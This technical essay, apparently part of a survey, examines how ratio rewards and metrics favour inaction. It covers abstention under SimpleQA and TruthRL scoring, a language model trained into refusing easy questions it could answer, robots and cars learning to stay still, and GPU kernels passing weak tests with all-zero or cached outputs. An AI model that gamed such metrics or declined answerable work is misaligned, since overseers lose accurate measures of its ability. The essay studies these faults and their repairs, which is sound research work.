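When Zhang and colleagues tightened their kernel test, GPT-5.5's average speed-up rose because its slower programs dropped out of the average. Accuracy over attempted questions can rise in the same way. It is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model tried to answer, so the model itself can remove a question from the measure by declining it, for example by replying "I don't know".

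Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. One model answers all of them and gets 700 right, for an accuracy of 70 percent. Another answers only ten easy ones and gets them all right, so it ranks higher, with an accuracy of 100 percent.

One more answer is expected to raise this average only if its chance of being right is above the current average. After ten correct answers out of ten, an eleventh can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. As with the cart's deliveries, a model can get the best score by doing almost nothing. A model that declines every question scores 0/0, or 0 if the denominator includes a guard constant.

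### The SimpleQA metrics

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions with one undisputed answer each. A language model grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper reports the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the same share among attempted questions, which it calls "correct given attempted". It then combines the two in an F-score, their harmonic mean:

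F = 2ab / (a + b)

Let a be the overall accuracy and b the accuracy over attempted questions. The F-score is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller number when the two are far apart. The model that answers everything has a = b = 0.70 and an F-score of 0.70. The model that answers ten questions has a = 0.01 and b = 1, so its F-score is 0.02/1.01, or about 0.02.

The same score can be written as

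F = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

The model controls how many questions it attempts, but the total number of questions is fixed. Dividing the number of correct answers by that total keeps the denominator from approaching zero, and a model that declines every question scores 0.

The F-score has the opposite weakness, because it rewards guessing. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues show that a model with at least a 50 percent chance of being right always gains by answering. The actual threshold is often much lower. On average, an answer with a chance q of being right adds 2q to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever q is above F/2 (own derivation). A guess therefore raises an F-score of 0.70 if it has more than a 35 percent chance of being right, and an F-score of 0.02 if it has more than a 1 percent chance.

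The F-score remains in use. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned the benchmark and cut it to 1,000 questions. The best model at its release, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F-score of 55.6 percent. At that level, a guess with a 28 percent chance of being correct raises the expected score. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a newer language model, uses the same score and describes abstention under it as "neither free nor fatal".

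The choice of metric can change the ranking of real models. On the original SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35 percent of the questions and GPT-4o only 1 percent. Claude answered a higher share of its attempted questions correctly (44.5 percent against 38.0), but GPT-4o answered a higher share of all questions correctly (38.2 percent against 28.9). These are test scores of finished models, so they don't show that either metric led a model to decline more often.

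### A penalty for wrong answers

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues also describe a score that closes the guessing loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, a declined question 0 and a wrong answer −p, and the average runs over all questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tie the penalty to a confidence threshold t:

p = t / (1 − t)

An answer with a chance q of being right then has an expected score of

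q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t) = (q − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive only if q is above t, so a model should answer when its confidence exceeds t and decline otherwise. A threshold of 50 percent gives a penalty of 1, 75 percent gives 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 90 percent gives 9.

Kalai and colleagues propose this rule for evaluations and want the instructions to state the threshold, as some school exams do. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers only as right or wrong, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

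The table adds an invented model that would also get 700 answers right if it answered everything. It declines 400 hard questions, on which it would have got 130 right.

| Model | Accuracy over attempted | F-score | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1,000, gets 700 right | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| Answers 600, gets 570 right | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
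| Answers 10, gets 10 right | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Answers none | 0/0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### When declining everything is the best policy

Under the penalty rule, a model should decline every question if its chance of answering correctly never exceeds t, or if its average accuracy is below t and it can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. With a penalty of 3, t is 75 percent, so a model with an average accuracy of 70 percent should decline all 1,000 questions if it can't identify its weak answers. If it can identify them, it scores 0.48 by declining only those questions.

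All eight models in the original SimpleQA results gave more wrong answers than right ones, so even with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, a model that declined every question would have outranked them all (own arithmetic). The eight models could probably have beaten that score by answering only when they were most confident, because their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, although they were consistently overconfident.

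A reward for declining raises the threshold further. If declining earns r, answering has a higher expected reward only when the probability of being correct is above (r + p)/(1 + p). *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) sets such a reward between 0 and 1 and uses it to control how often a model abstains. If a correct answer earns 1, no answer can score higher than declining when r = 1.

### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the rule with a penalty of 1 as a training reward. They trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them with and without retrieved documents. A larger language model judged the answers.

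The learning algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same question, as in the kernel training of Baronio and colleagues. With this reward, a response that declines to answer scores above the group average when there are more wrong answers than correct ones, and below it when there are more correct answers. The model therefore gets a separate signal for each question about whether to decline.

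The table shows Llama's results on CRAG with retrieved documents. The last column and most of the declined shares are own arithmetic.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy over attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| +1 if correct, otherwise −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| TruthRL with a rule-based judge | 0.0% | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0% |

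TruthRL training raised Qwen's correct answers from 49.0 to 50.4 percent, cut its wrong answers from 38.4 to 17.3 percent, and raised the share of questions it declined from 12.6 to 32.3 percent. On a set of hard questions that almost no method got right, the trained Llama declined 84.5 percent.

In the last row, the reward formula is the same, but Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a simple rule-based one, and the model declined nearly every question. They attribute this to the coarser training signal. A rule that rejects correct answers because of their wording would make every answer less likely to be marked correct. If that pushed most questions below the 50 percent threshold, declining them earned the most reward under that judge.

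Declining more often also led to fewer correct answers on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps. With retrieved documents, the Llama model trained with TruthRL got 15.0 percent right and 15.9 percent wrong and declined the rest, so it scored slightly below a model that declines everything. The version that was trained with a one-point penalty for declining got 26.1 percent right and 73.7 percent wrong.

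Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. By the formula above, rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 set the threshold at 25, 50 and 75 percent. The model declined 15.4, 24.0 and 33.7 percent of the CRAG questions, and its correct answers fell from 57.7 to 56.6 and then 50.5 percent, so even the positive reward did not make it collapse into always declining.

*TIAR* (2026) criticises TruthRL for fixing the threshold at 50 percent however hard the questions are. TIAR's reward for declining is 1 when all the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. But an attempt with a 50 percent chance of being correct is also worth 0 on average, so the threshold stays at 50 percent. The change only increases the reward lost by making the wrong choice on either side of the threshold (own derivation).

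### A model that stopped answering easy questions

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, measured step by step how a model shifted towards abstaining. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty for wrong answers on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model's first token was a choice between answering and refusing, and a refusal ended the response.

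The researchers tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model still got 94 to 97 percent of these questions right, so it had not lost the knowledge.

A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, so the penalties on hard questions had made the model refuse easy ones too. This can happen because the same parameters determine whether the model answers each question, and lowering its overall tendency to answer is the quickest way to avoid the penalties.

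The model then had great difficulty recovering. If it answers with probability P, the reward's effect on whether it answers is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at P = 0.5 but about 0.001 at P = 0.001. Language-model training usually also includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should pull it back towards answering. Che and colleagues show that the penalty's effect contains the same factor, so it vanishes along with the reward's.

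A designer watching the average reward would see no warning. The reward starts below zero because the model answers hard questions wrongly, and rises towards zero as the model declines more questions, so the training curve appears to show improvement. The best policy would score above zero by answering the easy questions and declining the hard ones, but training can get stuck at declining everything, which scores zero.

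A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, which a shorter run would have missed. After the recovery, the median probability of answering easy questions was back at 1.0 and the mean was 0.65.

Che and colleagues suggest that models trained with TruthRL kept answering some questions because answering everything may not have lost points on the training questions, especially with retrieved documents. The results with retrieval fit this explanation, since the untrained Llama already gave more right answers than wrong ones. The results without retrieval fit less well, because Qwen started with 30.6 percent right and 48.1 percent wrong on CRAG but still answered about a third of the questions after training. However, these are test scores, and the explanation depends on scores on the training questions.

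### When the learning algorithm changes the penalty

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and the policy affects this denominator too. In the kernel training, this division made a group's only passing program count the same regardless of its speed-up. Likewise, if one response in a group answers and all the others decline, training reinforces a right answer exactly as strongly as it discourages a wrong answer, whether the penalty for it is 1 or 9.

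When answers are this rare, the algorithm behaves as if the penalty were 1. A designer who sets the penalty to 9 wants the model to answer only above 90 percent confidence, but training pushes it to answer above 50 percent. Che and colleagues derived this effect and confirmed it in runs that trained only a small decision layer. TruthRL's penalty was already 1, so the effect didn't change its threshold. The collapse of the 1.5B model has another cause, because that experiment used an algorithm without this division.

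### Limiting abstention during training

A designer can lower the reward for declining when a model declines too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for declining that depends on how likely the model is to answer each question correctly. The reward also falls towards −1 when the share of declined questions in a training batch is far above the expected share, and rises towards 1 when it is far below.

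Che and colleagues instead remove the option to decline during training. The model has to answer every question, and training also produces a confidence c between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = 2y + 1 − (y − c)²

The last term is largest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. After training, the system shows an answer only if c is above the chosen threshold. For the 1.5B model, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47 percent to about 80 percent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. A separate readout calculated the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't test confidence that a model states in words.

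The 2y term discourages another way of avoiding the task, which is to give a deliberately wrong answer and report c = 0. Without the term, doing this would earn 1, while a model with a 40 percent chance of being right would earn 0.76 on average by making an honest attempt and reporting c = 0.4. With the term, the honest attempt earns 1.56 on average and the deliberately wrong answer still earns 1 (own arithmetic).

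## What the cases share, where they differ, and which changes remove the fault

The five cases divide different quantities, and different people or programs found the exploit.

| Case | Numerator | Denominator | Score for inaction | Who found the exploit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot | Motor power | The robot's own speed | 1, the maximum of the energy term | Training, though the cause of the standstill is uncertain | Divide by the commanded speed |
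| CARLA driving score | Distance covered, times a penalty | Length of the route | 0 for never starting, but parking early beats finishing | Human designers | Count infractions per kilometre, or soften the penalty |
| Merging traffic | Sum of all speeds | Number of cars | Higher than merging, if the car blocks the ramp | Training, in larger networks | Charge for each car until it arrives |
| Graphics-processor code | Running time of the reference | Running time of the program | 374 for the ReLU program | A model's own output, during an evaluation | A stronger correctness test |
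| Question answering | Correct answers | Attempted questions | 0/0 for none, 1 for a few easy ones | Nobody yet, with this ratio as the reward | Divide by all questions and penalise wrong answers |

The policy controls the denominator for the robot, the graphics code and the questions, but not in the two driving cases. CARLA divides by a fixed route length, and a car that waits on the ramp doesn't change the number of cars. In all five cases, doing less avoids something that lowers the score: energy use, infractions, slower traffic, running time or wrong answers. Inaction raises the score when avoiding these adds more than the missing work takes away.

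Only the traffic case is clear evidence that training finds such exploits. Liang and colleagues' robot stood still under a reward that may well have favoured running, and the reward that made Che and colleagues' model stop answering was not divided by the number of attempted questions.

### When a ratio favours inaction

Suppose training minimises c/a, where c is the cost and a is the achieved quantity. As a approaches 0, the ratio depends on whether c or a shrinks faster.

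If the cost shrinks faster than the distance travelled, the ratio of cost to distance falls towards 0 and the policy gains by doing less. For example, a robot that uses 50v² watts at speed v halves its energy per metre by halving its speed. If both shrink at the same rate, the ratio stays constant, so a cart that uses 2 J on every metre gains nothing from a longer or shorter trip. If some cost remains as the distance approaches 0, the ratio grows without limit. If the same cart also burns 5 J before it starts rolling, it uses 502 J per metre on a trip of 1 cm and 2.5 J per metre on a trip of 10 m.

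At exactly zero, the code determines the score. With a guard constant ε in the denominator and a resting cost c₀, an idle policy scores c₀/ε. If r is the lowest score that a working policy can reach, inaction wins when

c₀ < ε × r

For the original cart, ε = 0.01 and r ≈ 2 give the limit of 0.02 J. The cart that uses 5 J to start moving shows why a designer has to check both conditions. Its short trips score very poorly, but standing still scores best because it uses no energy.

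Guard constants also appear in the theory of ratio objectives. *Synthesizing Systems with Optimal Average-Case Behavior for Ratio Objectives* (von Essen and Jobstmann, 2011) constructs controllers that minimise one accumulated cost divided by another, with 1 added to the denominator. The 1 has no effect if the denominator grows without limit, but if both costs stay at zero forever, the ratio is 0/1, which is the best possible value.

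The paper's own example doesn't reward doing nothing. A server minimises the number of requests per useful acknowledgement, and its clients send requests whether or not it responds. A server that does nothing has an infinite ratio, because it acknowledges none of the requests it receives. The best server for two clients reached a ratio of about 1.2, so it answered about 10 of every 12 requests.

Inverting the ratio also changes the idle score. If the cart maximises distance/(energy + 0.01), standing still scores 0, which is now the worst value, and the full trip scores about 0.5. But the inverted ratio still allows the policy to creep. In a ten-second episode, the robot that uses 50v² watts would score best at about 4.5 mm/s (own arithmetic). Speed-up resembles this inverted ratio, but its numerator is the reference program's running time, which stays the same when the model's program does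 less.

### Averaging ratios and dividing totals

A designer also has to decide when to divide. Suppose an episode has two steps, a moving robot uses 10 J to cover 1 m in each step, and the code treats 0/0 as 0.

| Behaviour | Mean of the two ratios | Total energy over total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in both steps | 10 J/m | 10 J/m |
| Moves, then rests at no cost | 5 J/m | 10 J/m |
| Moves, then uses 1 J and drifts 1 cm | 55 J/m | 10.9 J/m |
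| Rests in both steps | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the ratios rewards every pause. A robot that rested in nine steps out of ten would cut its score to 1 J per metre without walking any more efficiently. Dividing the totals doesn't reward pauses, so only complete inaction is rewarded. When resting uses energy, averaging penalises pauses instead, because one slow step can outweigh many efficient ones. A robot that has to wait for a person to pass would then get a bad score.

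Liang and colleagues calculate their energy term at every step, so each motionless step can earn its full value. *Learning Human-like Locomotion* divides once per episode in its human-body training. This avoids rewarding pauses but makes it harder to tell which movements wasted energy.

Efficiency may also be the wrong goal for a task that happens only once. *Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) describes a game in which a win earns $1 and a loss costs $1. A cautious strategy always wins but needs 100 moves, so it earns $0.01 per move. A fast one wins only 60 percent of the time but needs about 10 moves, so it earns $0.02 per move on average. The fast strategy is better for someone who plays all day, but someone who plays once should choose the cautious one, and a robot with a single delivery to make is in the same position.

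### The weighted-sum threshold

A designer can avoid the division by paying for the achieved quantity and subtracting the cost:

R = w × a − c

An idle policy with no resting penalty earns 0. A policy that acts earns more only if w is greater than c/a, its penalty per unit achieved. So acting can beat idling only if w exceeds the lowest penalty per unit that any policy can attain. If the idle policy incurs a resting penalty c₀, the condition becomes w > (c − c₀)/a, because only the extra penalty from acting matters.

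*Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used a reward of this form for the Minitaur, a four-legged robot. The reward at each step is the distance in metres that the robot moves in the desired direction, minus 0.008 times the mechanical energy it uses in joules. Walking therefore gets a positive reward only if it uses less than 125 J per metre (1/0.008). A gait that uses 50 J per metre gains 0.6 points per metre, and one that uses 150 J loses 0.2 (own arithmetic).

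Tan and colleagues did not tune the weight, because their learning algorithm worked over a wide range of values. The threshold may explain why. Doubling the weight on energy lowers the limit to 62.5 J per metre, but this doesn't change whether a robot walks if its gait uses 30 J per metre. The reward also needs no survival bonus, because standing already earns 0.

The weighted sum also determines how fast the robot should go. Under the Minitaur's reward, the robot that uses 50v² watts would earn v − 0.4v² per second, which is highest at 1.25 m/s. Minimising energy per metre would have led the robot to slow to a halt. The best speed under the weighted sum depends on the energy weight, and doubling that weight halves the speed to 0.625 m/s. The designer therefore has to decide how many joules a metre is worth, which the ratio seemed to make unnecessary.

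### Dinkelbach's method

Dinkelbach's method, published in 1967, finds the weight λ automatically by replacing the ratio c/a with a series of weighted sums, c − λa. It starts with a guess at the lowest ratio as λ, finds the policy that minimises c − λa, and uses that policy's actual ratio as the next λ. It repeats these steps until λ stops changing.

*QUBO-Based Calibration for Regression Trees* (2026) uses the method to minimise a ratio and reports that the method converges quickly from any starting value of 0 or more. One of the conditions is that the denominator is positive for every option.

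Suppose the cart can travel the full 10 m using 20 J, stop at 8 m after using 12 J, or stay idle.

| Option | c − 3a | c − 1.5a | c − a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trip | −10 | 5 | 10 |
| Stop at 8 m | −12 | 0 | 4 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 3, the 8 m trip has the lowest value, and its ratio is 1.5 J per metre. With λ = 1.5, this trip scores 0 and the full trip scores worse, so the method has found the better of the two trips. But the idle cart also scores 0. If the method had started with λ = 1, it would have picked the idle cart and failed on calculating 0/0.

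The tie occurs in every problem of this kind. *Asynchronous Fractional Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Age-Minimal Mobile Edge Computing* (2024) relies on the fact that, at the optimal ratio, the weighted sum is 0 for the best policy and at least 0 for all others. An idle policy with no resting cost scores 0 for any λ. The optimal ratio therefore equals the weighted-sum threshold, and if a designer sets w to exactly that number, idling scores as well as the best policy.

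Work on ratio objectives usually excludes idle policies by assumption. Uribe Muriel and colleagues also fix the ratio, solve the weighted sum and then update the ratio, and they require every policy to have a positive expected cost in the denominator. Von Essen and Jobstmann allow some zero costs, but their linear program requires every strategy to incur some cost in the denominator. In *Balancing Timeliness and Privacy in Discrete-Time Updating Systems* (2025), the denominator is an average waiting time of at least one time step.

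In *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Ma and Liu (2025) apply the method to the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's extra return over a risk-free asset divided by the standard deviation of its return. They show that the successive ratios rise to the optimum. An investor who holds only the risk-free asset has no extra return and no risk, so the ratio is again 0/0.

The assumption is easy to satisfy when the denominator is elapsed time, because time passes whatever the policy does. It fails when the denominator is metres walked or questions attempted, because these depend on the policy's actions.

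A weight slightly above the threshold gets the cart moving but may not get it to the end of the track. In the example, the last 2 m use 8 J, or 4 J per metre. With w between 1.5 and 4, the cart gets the most reward by stopping at 8 m, and it gains from finishing the trip only if w is above 4. A designer who wants the whole task done should therefore base the weight on the part that uses the most energy per metre, because a weight based on the average would be too low.

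### Seven rewards for the same cart

The next table compares the original ratio with six changes. The full trip again uses 20 J for 10 m, and a badly driven cart uses 15 J and stops at 5 m.

| Reward | Full trip | Stops at 5 m | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus energy per metre, with a guard constant of 0.01 | −2.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Fixed denominator: −energy/10 | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Progress times efficiency: (metres/10) × exp(−energy per metre/10) | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0 |
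| Gate: 5 minus energy per metre, paid only on arrival | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum achievement: −100 for any trip under 5 m | −2.0 | −3.0 | −100 |
| Resting cost: 1 J added to every episode | −2.1 | −3.2 | −100 |
| Payment for moving: 3 per metre, minus energy | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the six changes put the full trip first. The fixed denominator fails here because the cart has no other reward term.

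### Fixed denominators

Dividing by the commanded speed, as Yang and colleagues did, stops the policy from shrinking the denominator. It also turns the term back into a plain energy penalty, which is still smallest at a standstill. Another term has to reward the task, and the weighted-sum threshold determines whether that reward is large enough. When the commanded speed is zero, the denominator is zero again, so that case needs a separate rule.

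A fixed denominator works better when the numerator measures something good, such as correct answers out of all questions. A policy that does nothing then gets the worst score without another term, though the reward doesn't penalise wrong guesses.

### Multiplying by progress

A reward that multiplies everything else by progress pays nothing to a policy that makes none. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained driving policies in CARLA with the reward

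r = progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Progress is the percentage of the route that the car covers in one step. Each factor p is 1, or lower if the car breaks a rule such as the speed limit. Serious infractions end the episode, and T is a final penalty of 1 for a collision or running a red light.

They compared it with the reward of an earlier system, Roach, which adds up separate terms for speed, position and direction. Under that reward, some policies learned to wait at green lights. The speed term rewards a car for standing at a red light, and CARLA's lights are red most of the time, so a car could get more reward by waiting for the next red phase than by driving on.

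The comparison also depended on the number of simulated steps per update. With 256 steps, the driving score was 34 for the additive reward and 21 for the product. With 1,024 steps, the score for the product rose to 38, while the score for the additive reward fell to 2 because the policy got stuck not driving on many routes, where it still collected reward for position and direction. With 300 million training steps and larger updates, the product reward reached a score of 64, compared with 73 for the rule-based driver PDM-Lite.

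CARLA's driving score is also a product of progress and penalties, yet it rewards parking early. It multiplies the whole distance by the penalties for all infractions, so a collision at 5 km reduces the credit for the first 5 km. Jaeger and colleagues instead multiply each step's progress by the factors for that step, so a later mistake can subtract at most the final penalty of 1. That penalty equals the reward for 1 percent of the route, so a car gains by driving on if it expects to cover more than another 1 percent before it crashes (own arithmetic, ignoring discounting).

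The product gives the policy less guidance, which probably explains its lower score with small updates. It also limits how harsh the penalties can be. If a policy early in training can't avoid breaking a rule, such as one about comfort, the factor for that rule has to stay above 0, or the policy gets no reward for moving. The charge T also has to be small, since a large one would penalise a car for starting to drive.

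Researchers now use both repairs to the driving score. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports the normalised score of Zimmerlin and colleagues on CARLA's long validation routes and the official score on two other benchmarks. *Safety2Drive* (2025) uses the same penalty formula as Leaderboard 2.1. Koran and colleagues describe that formula as a strong incentive to complete the route, but the incentive is weaker for poor drivers, whose score barely rises over the second half of the route.

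A similar reward for a walking robot would multiply speed by efficiency. The rewards of Fu, Yang, Tan, Liang and their colleagues all add a movement term to an energy term, so the following example is calculated, not tested. The reward is the fraction of the commanded speed that the robot reaches, capped at 1, times the energy factor exp(−energy per metre/1000). Under a command of 2 m/s, a gait that uses 100 J per metre earns 0.45 at 1 m/s and 0.90 at 2 m/s, and standing earns 0. The first steps therefore raise the reward, whereas under the reward of Liang and colleagues with α = 1.5, moving at 1 m/s scored lower than standing.

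### Gates

A gate fails if its test for "done" accepts work that wasn't done. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes such a gap in KernelBench's test of softmax, an operation that turns each row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The test rows have 393,216 entries, so a correct entry is about 0.0000025. At lower numerical precision, KernelBench accepts errors of up to 0.01, so an all-zero output passes.

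One faulty output had only 0.3 percent of its entries filled in, and its rows added up to 0.0026. The exploit appeared in ordinary sampling, without training on speed-up. Rescaling the inputs or reversing their signs, as Zhang and colleagues did, would not expose it under the same tolerance, because the correct entries stay tiny. The test needs a tolerance that shrinks with the correct output, or a check that each row adds up to 1.

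*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) suggests that a weak test can accept many kernels that a strict one rejects. KernelBench's original check accepted 2,472 of 2,638 kernels, and a stricter verifier rejected 1,487 of those. Under KernelBench's tightened tolerance, 1,263 kernels still passed its check but failed the stricter verifier.

Many of these kernels may work well in normal use. One failed because it returns an undefined value when the inputs reach a million. Another got its fourfold speed-up by returning the same block of memory on every call. The stricter verifier can't test programs that take no floating-point input, so it removes them from the statistics, including one with a recorded speed-up of 36.

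A gate can also check how a program gets its answer. Liu and colleagues found a program that skipped its kernel depending on whether PyTorch was in training or evaluation mode, so their check for kernels that never run covers both modes.

Even with a perfect gate, a policy that never passes it learns nothing from the gated reward. *Light-Loco-Parkour* trains a humanoid robot to cross obstacles, using a reward that the robot gets only once it is past the obstacle. To provide a signal earlier, the paper starts some episodes on the far side, where the robot collects the reward immediately, and adds a second reward that grows as the robot approaches the target.

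### A minimum level of achievement

Dinkelbach's method assumes a positive denominator, and the rules of a task can require one. Howard and colleagues did this in their search for robot designs by rejecting any robot that didn't exceed 1 m/s.

The policy may then do only the minimum. The robot that uses 50v² watts needs less energy per metre the slower it walks, so if it must walk at 1 m/s or faster, it would walk at exactly 1 m/s. A model that has to attempt at least 600 of 1,000 questions would choose the 600 easiest. The minimum therefore has to be the level the designer wants. A hard minimum also doesn't reward progress towards it, because a cart that covers 4 m scores as badly as one that never moves.

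### Charging for inaction

Penalising resting power makes an idle policy's energy per metre very high, but in a weighted sum it can favour falling over, as it would under Fu and colleagues' reward. If the Minitaur's reward also penalised 100 W of resting power, the robot that uses 50v² watts for movement would score −0.175 per second even at its best speed, so falling over at once would score higher than walking (own arithmetic).

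Ending the episode when the policy is idle can cause the same problem. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) trains a car in CARLA with a reward that subtracts the difference between its forward speed and a target of 5, so a stationary car loses at least 5 points per step. The episode ends if the car stays slow for too long, which stops these losses. A car that collides loses 500 points. If the episode ends before the losses from standing still reach 500, a car that would crash almost immediately gets a higher total reward by not moving.

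The penalty therefore has to continue for as long as the task would have lasted, or the designer has to subtract the remaining penalties from the reward when the episode ends. De Asis and colleagues' correction for shifted rewards takes the second approach.

### A bonus for moving

*Light-Loco-Parkour* uses a speed bonus to get its overcautious robot across stepping stones and balance beams. The robot receives a bonus of 1.5 whenever its forward speed is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. The paper uses this instead of a more common remedy, rewarding the robot for getting closer to a target position, because this robot doesn't track its position.

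The wide band lets the robot slow down to place its feet without losing the bonus. If the command is 1 m/s, the robot earns the full 1.5 at 0.3 m/s. A separate term, worth up to 2.0, still favours the exact speed. Below 0.3 m/s the bonus is 0, so a robot that creeps gets no more of it than one that stands.

In simulation, the finished robot crossed the stepping stones and the balance beam in almost every trial. The main comparison doesn't include a variant without the bonus, so the size of the bonus's effect is unknown.

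The bonus rewards speed whether or not the robot crosses the obstacle, so a robot could also earn it by walking past. The reward therefore also needs its penalties for turning away from the commanded heading and moving against the commanded direction. Because the bonus divides the actual speed by the commanded speed, it is undefined when the command is to stand still.

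## How to test whether a reward separates the finished task from inaction

A designer can find most of these faults before training starts. The four steps, from least to most demanding, are to calculate the return for doing nothing, score a set of scripted episodes, run a do-nothing agent through the real scoring code, and plot the unnormalised quantities during training.

### Step 1: Calculate the idle return by hand

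The designer writes down the value of each reward term when the policy does nothing, including any term that becomes 0/0, and adds up these values over an episode. If the total exceeds the total reward a good policy would get, the designer has to change the reward.

The calculation is worth doing even for simple formulas. Suppose a robot moving at speed v should run at a target speed v*. One reward is 1 − |v − v*|/v*, and a very similar one is 1 − |v − v*|/(2v*).

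| Actual speed | Dividing by v* | Dividing by 2v* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half the target | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The target | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the target | 0 | 0.5 |

*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) trains a virtual rat with the version of the reward that divides by v*, so a motionless rat earns nothing. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2024), a simulated four-legged robot that stands still earns 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, which is what dividing by 2v* would give.

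At speeds between 0 and twice the target speed, the reward that divides by 2v* equals half the reward that divides by v*, plus 0.5. Adding a constant to a reward can change which policy ranks first when an episode can end early. The rat's episodes last 1,000 steps, or 10 seconds, but end immediately if it falls. Suppose the rat runs at exactly the target speed until it falls. Under the reward that divides by v*, running scores higher than standing still, however soon the rat falls. Under the reward that divides by 2v*, standing still scores 500 over the episode, so the rat must run for more than 5 seconds to score higher (own arithmetic, as in the rest of this step).

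Discounting also changes the answer. The rat's training uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so standing still has a discounted return of 50 under the 2v* version. Running for 0.7 seconds and then falling gives a higher return. The designer should therefore calculate the idle return with and without the training discount factor.

The added 0.5 also means that a smaller penalty from other terms can make standing score higher than running. If running incurs an energy penalty of 0.6 per step and standing incurs none, running scores 0.4 per step under either version. Standing scores 0 when the reward divides by v* and 0.5 when it divides by 2v*, so it beats running only in the second version.

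It isn't always obvious which output amounts to doing nothing. Bhattasali and colleagues' robot takes target joint positions and stands still when every output is zero. If the outputs were motor torques, zeros would let the legs go limp. The virtual rat's policy outputs corrections to a previously trained movement controller, so when the outputs are zero, that controller makes whatever movement it would make by itself.

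### Step 2: Rank scripted episodes

A reward that ranks good work above idling can still misrank the episodes in between. The designer should script several kinds of episode and write down the order they should rank in before calculating the scores. The next table does this for the cart, with 10 m of track. The rewards are the original ratio with its guard constant, two versions that reward distance and subtract energy, and progress times efficiency, which is (metres/10) × exp(−energy per metre/10).

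| Episode | Energy per metre, negative | 3 per metre minus energy | 6 per metre minus energy | Progress times efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good success: 10 m, 20 J | −2.0 | 10 | 40 | 0.82 |
| Clumsy success: 10 m, 35 J | −3.5 | −5 | 25 | 0.70 |
| Early stop: 5 m, 10 J | −2.0 | 5 | 20 | 0.41 |
| Failed attempt: tips over at 3 m, 12 J | −4.0 | −3 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Minimal movement: 1 cm, 0.02 J | −1.0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
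| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original ratio ranks idling first and minimal movement second. A reward of 3 per metre ranks the good trip above idling but the clumsy trip below it, so a test with only the good trip and idling would miss the problem. A cart that is still learning will probably manage clumsy trips before good ones, and training would then push it back towards standing still. Any reward above 3.5 per metre corrects this, and any reward above 5 per metre also ranks the clumsy full trip above the well-driven half trip.

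The last two rewards still rank the failed attempt above idling. This is useful when tipping over does no harm, because it encourages attempts, but if tipping over wrecks the cart, the failed attempt should rank lowest.

Published rewards for self-driving cars often get this comparison wrong. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely. They wrote to the papers' authors for missing details and could then calculate returns for nine of the ten rewards. They compared the undiscounted returns of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space.

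Anyone with a stake would presumably rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain crash, but only two of the nine rewards ranked the outcomes that way. The other seven gave the crash a higher return, probably because the reward for completing half the trip outweighed the collision penalty.

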